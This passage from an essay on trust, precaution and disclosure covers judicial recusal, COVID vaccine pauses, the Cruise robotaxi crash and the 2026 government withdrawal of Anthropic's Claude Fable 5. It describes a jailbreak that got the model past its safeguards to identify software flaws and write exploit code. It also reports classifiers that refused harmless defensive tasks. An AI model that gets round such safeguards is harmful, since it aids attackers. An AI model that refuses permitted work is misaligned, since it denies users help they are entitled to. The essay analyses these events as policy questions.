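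American federal law similarly requires a judge to step aside from any case in which his impartiality "might reasonably be questioned" (28 U.S.C. 455(a)). In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a judge who sat on the board of a university with a financial interest in his case. He had forgotten about the interest when he decided the case, but the Court still held that he had broken the rule and that his judgment couldn't stand.

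Judges must appear impartial as well as be impartial, because nobody can observe impartiality directly. A biased judge may sincerely think he is fair, and the parties can see only whom he works for and who advises him. A court also needs the losing side to accept a ruling it thinks is wrong. If losers believe that judges favour their friends, they have less reason to obey, and even fair rulings settle fewer disputes.

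This kind of trust affects the benefit in the net-value calculation. A chatbot that correctly tells a client to go to hospital helps her only if she believes it. Suppose the nonprofit's chatbot is worth $400,000 when all its clients act on its advice. If a scandal leads 40% of them to ignore it, and they account for 40% of the benefit, the chatbot's value falls to $240,000, even though its answers are as good as before. The clients bear this loss, which is separate from any harm to the institution's reputation.

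However, the rule for judges gives appearances less power than it seems to, because it settles who decides a case, not how the case comes out. A judge who convicted an innocent man because the town thought him guilty would be doing something much worse than looking biased. Courts also ask what a reasonable person who knew the facts would think. In 2004 newspapers urged Justice Antonin Scalia to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, with whom he had gone duck hunting. Scalia refused, arguing that the question depended on the actual facts and not on what the press had reported. He added that nobody could take his place on the Supreme Court, whereas another judge can usually take over a trial. Many critics thought he had misjudged his own case, but if courts didn't test suspicions against the facts, anyone who could stir up enough suspicion could force a judge off a case.

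An AI laboratory can follow the judges' example by letting outsiders test its models, and a charity can do so by excluding staff from the decision if their bonuses depend on a release. These measures are a fairly small burden, and nobody has to alter the estimate of direct harm to suit the audience. Withholding a safe and useful system only because it looks dangerous is closer to convicting the innocent man.

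### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the common aim of "rebuilding trust". People are better off trusting only those who deserve it. Bernard Madoff's investors, for example, should have trusted him much less. On her account, someone is trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable. An institution can work on those qualities and give people evidence of them, but people decide for themselves whether to trust it.

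People can trust a source less or more than it deserves. In Happyville, the director was right about the water and nobody believed him. Some users of Tessa, the eating disorder charity's chatbot, may have trusted it even though it gave dangerous advice. A campaign that raised trust in Tessa would have increased the direct harm.

O'Neill also doubts that transparency creates trust by itself. An institution can publish a great deal that nobody can check, and people who know that everything they write will become public may write evasively. She thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. A precaution is therefore good evidence of trustworthiness only if a careless institution would struggle to copy it. Any laboratory can announce that it takes safety seriously, but a laboratory with a dangerous model has a lot to lose by letting independent testers publish whatever they find.

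### Did pausing vaccines protect trust?

Officials who suspend a product often say this protects public confidence, while their critics say it destroys it. Researchers were already surveying people about vaccination when governments in Europe and the United States suspended two COVID-19 vaccines in spring 2021.

By 10 March, European regulators knew of 30 cases of blood clots among about 5 million people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. Over the following week, most European governments suspended its use. On 18 March, the European Medicines Agency said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of those governments resumed using it. On 13 April, American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million recipients, and they lifted the pause ten days later.

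Jain and Lorgelly's *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (2022) is the best test of whether the European suspensions reduced vaccination. They compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that didn't, before and after the pause. Pausing was associated with a 0.52% fall in first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine and a 1.49% fall in full vaccination, and both differences could easily be chance. But people in the countries that didn't pause also heard about the suspensions, which may have hidden part of the effect. Vaccines were also scarce, so if one person turned down a dose, someone else was usually waiting for it, and a moderate loss of confidence might not have shown up in the totals.

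*Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy*, a VoxEU article by Deiana and colleagues, compares AstraZeneca injections in Italy with Pfizer injections, which had followed a parallel trend until March. After the four-day suspension of AstraZeneca, its injection rate was 55% below the expected level, and two weeks later it was 58% below. Earlier news reports of clots had produced no detectable change, so people seem to have reacted more to the authorities' doubts than to the press. The study doesn't show how many people went unvaccinated, since many may have taken Pfizer instead.

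Surveys also found that people lost confidence in the suspended vaccine in particular. In the Danish study *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (2021), people rated AstraZeneca's safety at 5.4 out of 10 and Pfizer's at 8.3. For *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (2022), De Vries, Claassen and colleagues surveyed 2,628 Dutch people in two rounds, before and after the suspension. Intentions to get vaccinated didn't change, and trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But willingness to take AstraZeneca was 0.7 points lower than willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine in general.

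The studies disagree about whether the suspensions also damaged confidence in vaccination as a whole. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used daily survey data from eight countries to compare answers given on 10 March, the day before the first national suspensions, with answers over the next six days. Acceptance of vaccines fell by 11 percentage points in the five countries that suspended AstraZeneca that week and barely moved in the other three. But the Danish study found 89% of people willing to be vaccinated both in February and in late March.

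Petersen and colleagues point out that acceptance had been rising until 10 March, so a study that starts in February could miss a fall from the peak. But their own starting point is a single day with only about 70 respondents per country. They also mention daily Danish data from a yes-or-no question that showed no drop, and suggest that people had become less certain without changing their minds. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used a larger survey of more than 35,000 people across the EU. It found that hesitancy rose by 4 points in the week after the suspensions, and that the effect then mostly faded. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) also found a modest rise in the countries that suspended the vaccine. Acceptance probably did dip, but only slightly and briefly.

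The Johnson & Johnson pause applied to the whole country, so American researchers had no comparison group and could only look for a break in the trend. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no such break in Census Bureau surveys, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) found a slight shift in favour of vaccination among 1,143 unvaccinated people who were re-interviewed.

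Other American figures look worse but are harder to interpret. In CMU Delphi's *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension* (2021), the share of unvaccinated people who gave side effects as a reason for hesitating rose from 22% to 29%. But eager people left this group every day as they got vaccinated. If 40 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and 30 of the eager ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share of those remaining rises from 40% to 57% without anyone changing their mind. Among all respondents, vaccinated or not, CMU Delphi found only a small increase.

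The same problem affects the most alarming estimate, which comes from Kohler's Stanford honours thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022). Kohler's model implied that 11 million more Americans would have had a vaccine by mid-June without the pause, and he concluded that the pause may have caused up to 500 deaths, far more than it prevented. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* (2021) attributes the slowdown to a shortage of people eager to be vaccinated, since most of them already had been. Kohler's figure depends on how quickly that shortage would have slowed the campaign anyway, which is very hard to know.

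The American vaccine pause had opposite effects on different people. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, described the pause to survey respondents and asked how it affected them. Their answers depended heavily on whether they trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the two agencies that had ordered the pause.

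| Effect of learning about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |

The first two rows cover unvaccinated people only. These self-reports don't reliably show cause and effect, since people who already disliked vaccines may have welcomed another reason to avoid them. But Carrieri and colleagues found a similar split in Europe without asking people for their reasons. After the suspensions, hesitancy rose by over 8 points more among people with low trust in science than among people with high trust, whose hesitancy hardly changed.

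None of these studies compares a pause with the alternative officials feared most, which was continuing and having the public learn later that they had known about the clots. There is some indirect evidence. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, about 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and most of those said key information was missing. Petersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which frankness about a vaccine's drawbacks lowered acceptance but sustained trust in the health authorities.

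### The price of admitting to AI

Disclosure can also reduce trust when nobody has found a fault. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who judged professors, job applicants, designers and others. In each experiment, people trusted someone who disclosed using AI in their work less than someone who didn't. Trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI in grading, 18% for a firm that used it in advertisements and 20% for graphic designers, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Saying that a human had checked the work, or that AI had only proofread it, didn't prevent the loss of trust. Making disclosure compulsory didn't prevent it either, according to *The Transparency Dilemma*, although the loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

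In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the effect. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Half also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and they trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to large, though a replication gave the same pattern. Participants who learned about ChatGPT also thought the director was less committed, less authentic and less typical in his methods. A dismissal letter may be an unusually bad place to use AI, since people expect a manager to write one himself.

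Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always reduce trust. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when a label disclosed the use of AI. Without a label, looking for signs of AI, such as the word "delve", distracted them. Many of these experts already regarded disclosure as good practice, so they may have taken it as a sign of integrity. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust in a news article but a one-line disclosure didn't. Both made readers more likely to check the article's sources. O'Neill would presumably count that as a success, because readers who check have better grounds for any trust they end up with.

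Where disclosing AI use lowers trust, people gain by hiding it, unless somebody else reveals it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of her clients' trust by disclosing and 40%, an invented figure, if she were exposed. On average, she loses less by keeping quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the chance is 10% each year, the cumulative chance passes 50% in the seventh year. A freelancer with one-off clients may well avoid exposure, but a charity that hopes to advise the same community for decades probably won't. This calculation also leaves out the clients, who might have refused AI work if they had known.

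Hiding a fault is much riskier for an institution than hiding how it does its work. People who learn that a designer used ChatGPT may think she is lazy, but if they learn that a company concealed what its product did to someone, they have reason to doubt everything else it has told them about safety.

### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

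Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and played video of the crash. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise said nothing about the dragging. The department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

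On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Another state agency suspended Cruise's permit to carry paying passengers. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned.

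A law firm hired by Cruise and General Motors reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. Staff had tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. A federal safety regulator separately fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports.

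The crash revealed a serious fault. A car that starts moving with a person underneath it needs fixing before it carries anyone else, however robotaxis compare with human drivers overall, and the regulator might have suspended the permits sooner if it had heard everything on 3 October. But Cruise's lack of candour seems to have made the consequences much worse. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV only asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated. In November, Cruise issued a software fix for the dragging fault, but the driverless service never returned. The two cases aren't a clean comparison, because the October injuries were far more serious.

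The DMV also had good reason to treat candour as evidence about actual risk. Regulators depend on a company's own recordings and reports to estimate how dangerous its cars are. If the company leaves out the worst twenty feet of one crash, regulators have to consider what it left out of the others. Their estimate of direct harm rises and becomes less certain, even if the cars are no worse than before.

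Cost and competition also contributed to the end of the service. When General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, it cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Cruise's rival Waymo had kept its permits and grown. The lost year made it much harder for Cruise to catch up, but Cruise might still have run out of money even if it had been completely candid.

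### Distrust and the demand for rules

AI companies have little trust to lose. About three-quarters of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrusted both the technology and the executives promoting it. These surveys can't show which companies deserve the distrust, but they suggest that a company's own assurances will persuade few people.

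*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that distrustful people support giving government more power over companies, even when they distrust the government as well. The paper measured distrust by the share of people in each country who told the World Values Survey that you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation mainly by the number of legal steps needed to open a business. Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The paper's estimate, adjusted for income, education and population, implies that a country where 80% of people are distrustful has about 77% more steps than one where 40% are. Results were similar for distrust of companies in particular.

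Their model explains why people would want rules from officials they think are corrupt. Some people grow up "civic", meaning considerate of others, and some don't. An uncivic person who starts a business harms everyone else, for example by polluting. When voters expect many such businesses, they vote to restrict who may open one. The officials who enforce the restriction come from the same population, so many of them take bribes. Voters accept this because they fear unrestricted businesses more. The model has two stable outcomes, one with high trust and few rules, the other with low trust, many rules and a lot of corruption.

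The correlation doesn't show that distrust causes regulation, and Aghion and colleagues think each affects the other. It also disappears among poor countries. They attribute this partly to formerly socialist countries, which had little regulation and a lot of distrust, and which they think had not yet settled into either outcome. Rules about opening a shop also differ from rules about releasing an AI model. Still, the correlation gives AI companies reason to doubt that distrust of government will protect them from regulation.

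In the model, people's distrust is accurate, because businesses are uncivic where people expect them to be. The public may be less able to distinguish careful AI laboratories from careless ones. If people distrust both equally and demand the same rules for both, a laboratory gains less by being careful and has more reason to become as careless as people already think it is. Rules that reward proven safety, for instance by letting a laboratory release a model sooner after it passes independent tests, would give it a reason to stay careful.

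### When a precaution reassures people

Suppose a charity discovers that its chatbot has told two clients the wrong dose of a common medicine. It switches off all answers about medication, tells clients what went wrong, and says that a nurse will check 500 test answers within ten days. It also says in advance how many errors would keep the feature off. Clients who already trust the charity will probably take this as evidence that someone is checking, much as people who trusted the CDC did when it paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Clients who don't may take it as proof that they were right, but they can still see whether the charity keeps its word.

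If the charity instead withdraws a chatbot "out of an abundance of caution", without having found a fault, clients learn little except that the charity is afraid. They may reasonably assume that it knows something it isn't telling them. The charity will also find it hard to bring the chatbot back, because it can't point to a fault it has fixed or a test the chatbot has passed to show that something has changed.

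A distrusted institution may need someone else to announce the result. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey shortly before and shortly after the EMA's statement on AstraZeneca. Willingness to be vaccinated was almost 50 percentage points higher after the statement. This estimate is implausibly large and rests on about 130 answers, with a margin of error running from 21 to 83 points. Most governments also resumed using the vaccine within hours, so the statement can't explain the whole increase. Some increase still makes sense, since the EMA had reviewed the evidence for all the countries at once and had not ordered the suspensions itself.

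Jain and Lorgelly advise regulators not to abandon their usual safety procedures just because they fear for public confidence. This applies equally to officials tempted to hide a risk and those tempted to pause a product for show. Pauses can also do direct harm. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reports that South Africa had no other vaccine to offer when it copied the American pause, so its programme for health workers stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning. A charity whose chatbot is the only advice its clients can get at night should consider the harm of leaving them without it before switching it off to look careful.

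## Official alarm: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models and at first gave no specific reason. Cruise had known what it had to fix, because California's regulators told the company why they were suspending its permits. Alarm among officials can harm a developer more than alarm among donors or users, because officials can order a withdrawal and the developer has to obey even while it argues that they are mistaken. A charity that thinks its donors are mistaken can accept the loss and carry on.

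### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had the company's strongest safeguards to date.

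Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon had no obvious reason to hurt Anthropic, since it belongs to the same partner programme and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June imposing export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on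 the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter cited national security without giving details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The directive was aimed at foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, including security teams who were using the models to find flaws in their own software.

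On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access began to return the next day. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days before its withdrawal, which lasted nearly nineteen days.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

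Anthropic thought the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get Fable 5 back on sale.

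Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international agreement about exports of weapons and dual-use technology, reached a similar conclusion. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she calls the restrictions "heavy handed" and argues that the researchers only got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had given her the report, so it had some say in who assessed the evidence, but her reputation didn't depend on the company's sales.

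Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. They wrote that models like Mythos were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and pointed out that the government hadn't restricted a similar OpenAI model, Daybreak. The signers use such models at work and wanted them back. Moussouris, who also signed, described their conviction as "whatever the paper says, it is not worth kneecapping our defenses", which is more a judgement about the value of access than a finding about the jailbreak.

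The letter also contradicts Anthropic, which had described Mythos 5 as better at this work than any other model. That description may be partly advertising, but an official who believed it had more reason to worry than one who believed the signers.

In its post announcing the model's return, Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them. It says the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though the phrase is Anthropic's. If this account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly even of the earlier safeguards, which had alarmed the department.

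The government publicly offered much less support for its position. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. This doesn't directly conflict with Anthropic's tests, because Anthropic was estimating the harm from one known jailbreak, while the officials seem to have been worried about what else an adversary might find.

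How much the known jailbreak should have worried officials depends on how often well-guarded models have minor jailbreaks. Suppose an official initially sees a 5% chance that Fable 5's safeguards are too weak to keep a hostile government from using the model's most dangerous abilities. Weak safeguards would almost certainly have a minor jailbreak within days, say 90% of the time. If strong safeguards would have one only 10% of the time, the Amazon report raises the official's estimate from 5% to 32%. But if strong safeguards would have one 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to about 7%.

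The second assumption is more plausible. Anthropic had said at launch that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Testers, including teams from the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Still, a 7% chance could justify caution if the possible harm included attacks on power grids or banks, and showing that weaker models can match one harmless result doesn't rule out such attacks.

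### What the new classifier bought

Anthropic protects Fable 5 partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Because dangerous requests can resemble harmless ones, the company sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On launch day, security workers joked online about the basic defensive tasks that Fable 5 refused. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to answer requests in the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities beyond it.

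During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead.

But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier prevents very little harm from this technique, because it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which can do the same thing. If the tests were wrong and Fable 5 did offer something extra, the classifier prevents more harm, but the government also had better grounds for its order. Either way, the classifier may add some safety by keeping attackers further from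 the abilities that matter.

The main benefit of the classifier therefore seems to have been permission to operate. Anthropic might well have fixed the same gap if someone other than the government had reported it, since it wants to hear about weaknesses in its safety margin. But it would have been less likely to rush out a fix that blocked more of its customers' harmless work for a jailbreak it considered minor, and to that extent the fix was a concession to the government.

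The trade was probably still good for users. Suppose Fable 5 is worth $20 million a day to them and the extra blocking destroys 2% of that, or $400,000 a day. Ending the suspension one day sooner then offsets 50 days of extra blocking. But the blocking continues until Anthropic refines the classifier, so the losses could eventually outweigh that one-time gain. The company has promised to refine it, but may hesitate to loosen a safeguard it built to satisfy the government, because officials would blame it for the next jailbreak. On 2 July, the day after access returned, Moussouris was already complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

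Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much these promises, rather than the classifier, persuaded officials to lift the controls. The promises could improve safety more than the classifier does, since government testers might find serious weaknesses before release. But the government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and that didn't prevent the alarm in June.

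### Caution, misunderstanding or leverage

The best defence of the directive is that officials had to decide before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. They could lift a suspension within days, whereas waiting risked an irreversible attack on a hospital or a bank. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is otherwise scathing about the administration, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

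This is a better explanation of why officials acted than of how they did. The suspension also created a risk, because defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. When American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, they announced which cases of clotting had worried them, so outside doctors could look for more. Commerce could likewise have told Anthropic exactly what it feared, so the company could run the relevant tests that weekend.

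On 12 June, Anthropic attributed the government's action to "a misunderstanding". The vague letter and the results from weaker models make this plausible, but the government's account is different. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). On this account, officials were judging the company's response as well as the jailbreak, much as California's regulators treated Cruise's lack of candour as evidence about its cars. Officials also lifted the controls only after Anthropic had built a new classifier. This counts against a simple misunderstanding, which a better explanation should have been enough to clear up.

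Other critics suspected that the government was using safety as a pretext. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours restrictions on some AI exports, told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", and questioned whether objective national security concerns were driving the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. The article also says it is hard to tell concern for safety from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

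Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as answering whether the government had singled Anthropic out. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration, so the request makes a grudge against Anthropic a less likely explanation. But it doesn't rule out that the government wanted leverage over the whole industry. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

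Caution probably played a real part, but the public evidence can't show how large. If officials had announced beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a suspension, outsiders could have checked whether this one qualified. Without such a standard, outsiders can't tell a sincere overreaction from a pretext.

### Licensing without a licence

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. The order said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. Critics on the left and right now argue that the United States has a licensing system anyway, because developers have reason to wait for approval before a release even though they don't formally need a licence. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), whose author predicted this when Trump signed the order,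 cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but it began on 26 June with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The company said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July the administration cleared the models for a broad launch. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

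By October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) lists these gaps in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. In the worst cases he imagines, the government gives one political party early access to a model but not the other, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He doesn't allege that either has happened, but secrecy would make such favours hard to detect.

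An unpublished standard also changes how a careful developer spends its money. Suppose a laboratory estimates a 20% chance that officials will block its next model, which would cost it $60 million. It can spend $1 million either on safeguards that reduce expected direct harm by $3 million or on meetings in Washington that halve the chance of a block, for an expected saving of $6 million. If officials don't say how safeguards affect their decisions, the meetings look like the better investment, even though they make nobody safer. If approval depended on an independent test of the safeguards, spending on them could reduce both the expected harm and the chance of a block.

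The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export rules a "strained fit" for restricting access to a model. It notes that in May 2025 the administration itself rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic takes a similar position. In its statement of 12 June, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". RANE worries that any restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, and clearer rules would only partly address that concern.

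Such a law would also have to define which models officials may review. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can stay just under a threshold, or make a finished model more capable with a little extra training. The article therefore recommends combining any threshold with tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports and checks on how widely the developer will release the model.

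### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

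The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor finds the level by adding up scores on four criteria.

| Criterion | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up even expert attackers | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth of the gain | Works for many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
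| Ease of weaponisation | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scale roughly follows the definition of actual risk as probability times harm. Capability gain and breadth indicate how much harm an attacker could do, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability indicate how likely an attack is. The scores can be added instead of multiplied if each point multiplies the risk by the same factor. For example, if each point triples the risk, 3 points for capability gain multiply it by 27 and 2 points for discoverability multiply it by 9. The total of 5 points multiplies it by 243, which is 27 × 9.

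A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero scores CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous it is. This makes sense because an attacker who gains nothing can do no extra harm. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have been serious. The same output would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

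On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score CJS-0. Officials might have disagreed, but they would have had to say which criterion Anthropic had scored too low. If they thought Fable 5 had given attackers something new, CAISI could have tested several weaker models on the same task and compared the results. The two sides would then have argued more about a test either could repeat and less about whether Anthropic was reckless or the government hostile.

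However, the scale would not have addressed the officials' broader worry, because it rates a known jailbreak and not what that jailbreak implies about undiscovered ones. Assessors may also raise the final level above the calculated one, for instance if a developer has no quick fix, but they may never lower it. This rule adds some caution, but it also lets alarmed officials influence the final level in a way that reassuring experts can't.

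Under the capability criterion, when a careless company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models also count as less serious, because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Safeguards do vary between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A government that scored only new jailbreaks might focus on the best-guarded models and miss the models that made those jailbreaks redundant.

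Developers also need to hear about jailbreaks before anyone can score them. Anthropic now lets anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* welcomes this programme but calls it narrow, because it pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which leaves outside researchers few good ways to report them.

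In November the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's backing could make such a scale a common standard among its members, although xAI, which makes Grok, is not one of them.

Developers would still be scoring their own failures unless an independent body did it. A government could give that job to CAISI and announce in advance that it would consider suspending a model only at CJS-3 or above. The one exception would be a short emergency suspension while CAISI ran its tests. Officials could still act on a Friday evening, but by the following week they would have to publish a score or let the model return.

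## Which risks are neglected when attention sets priorities

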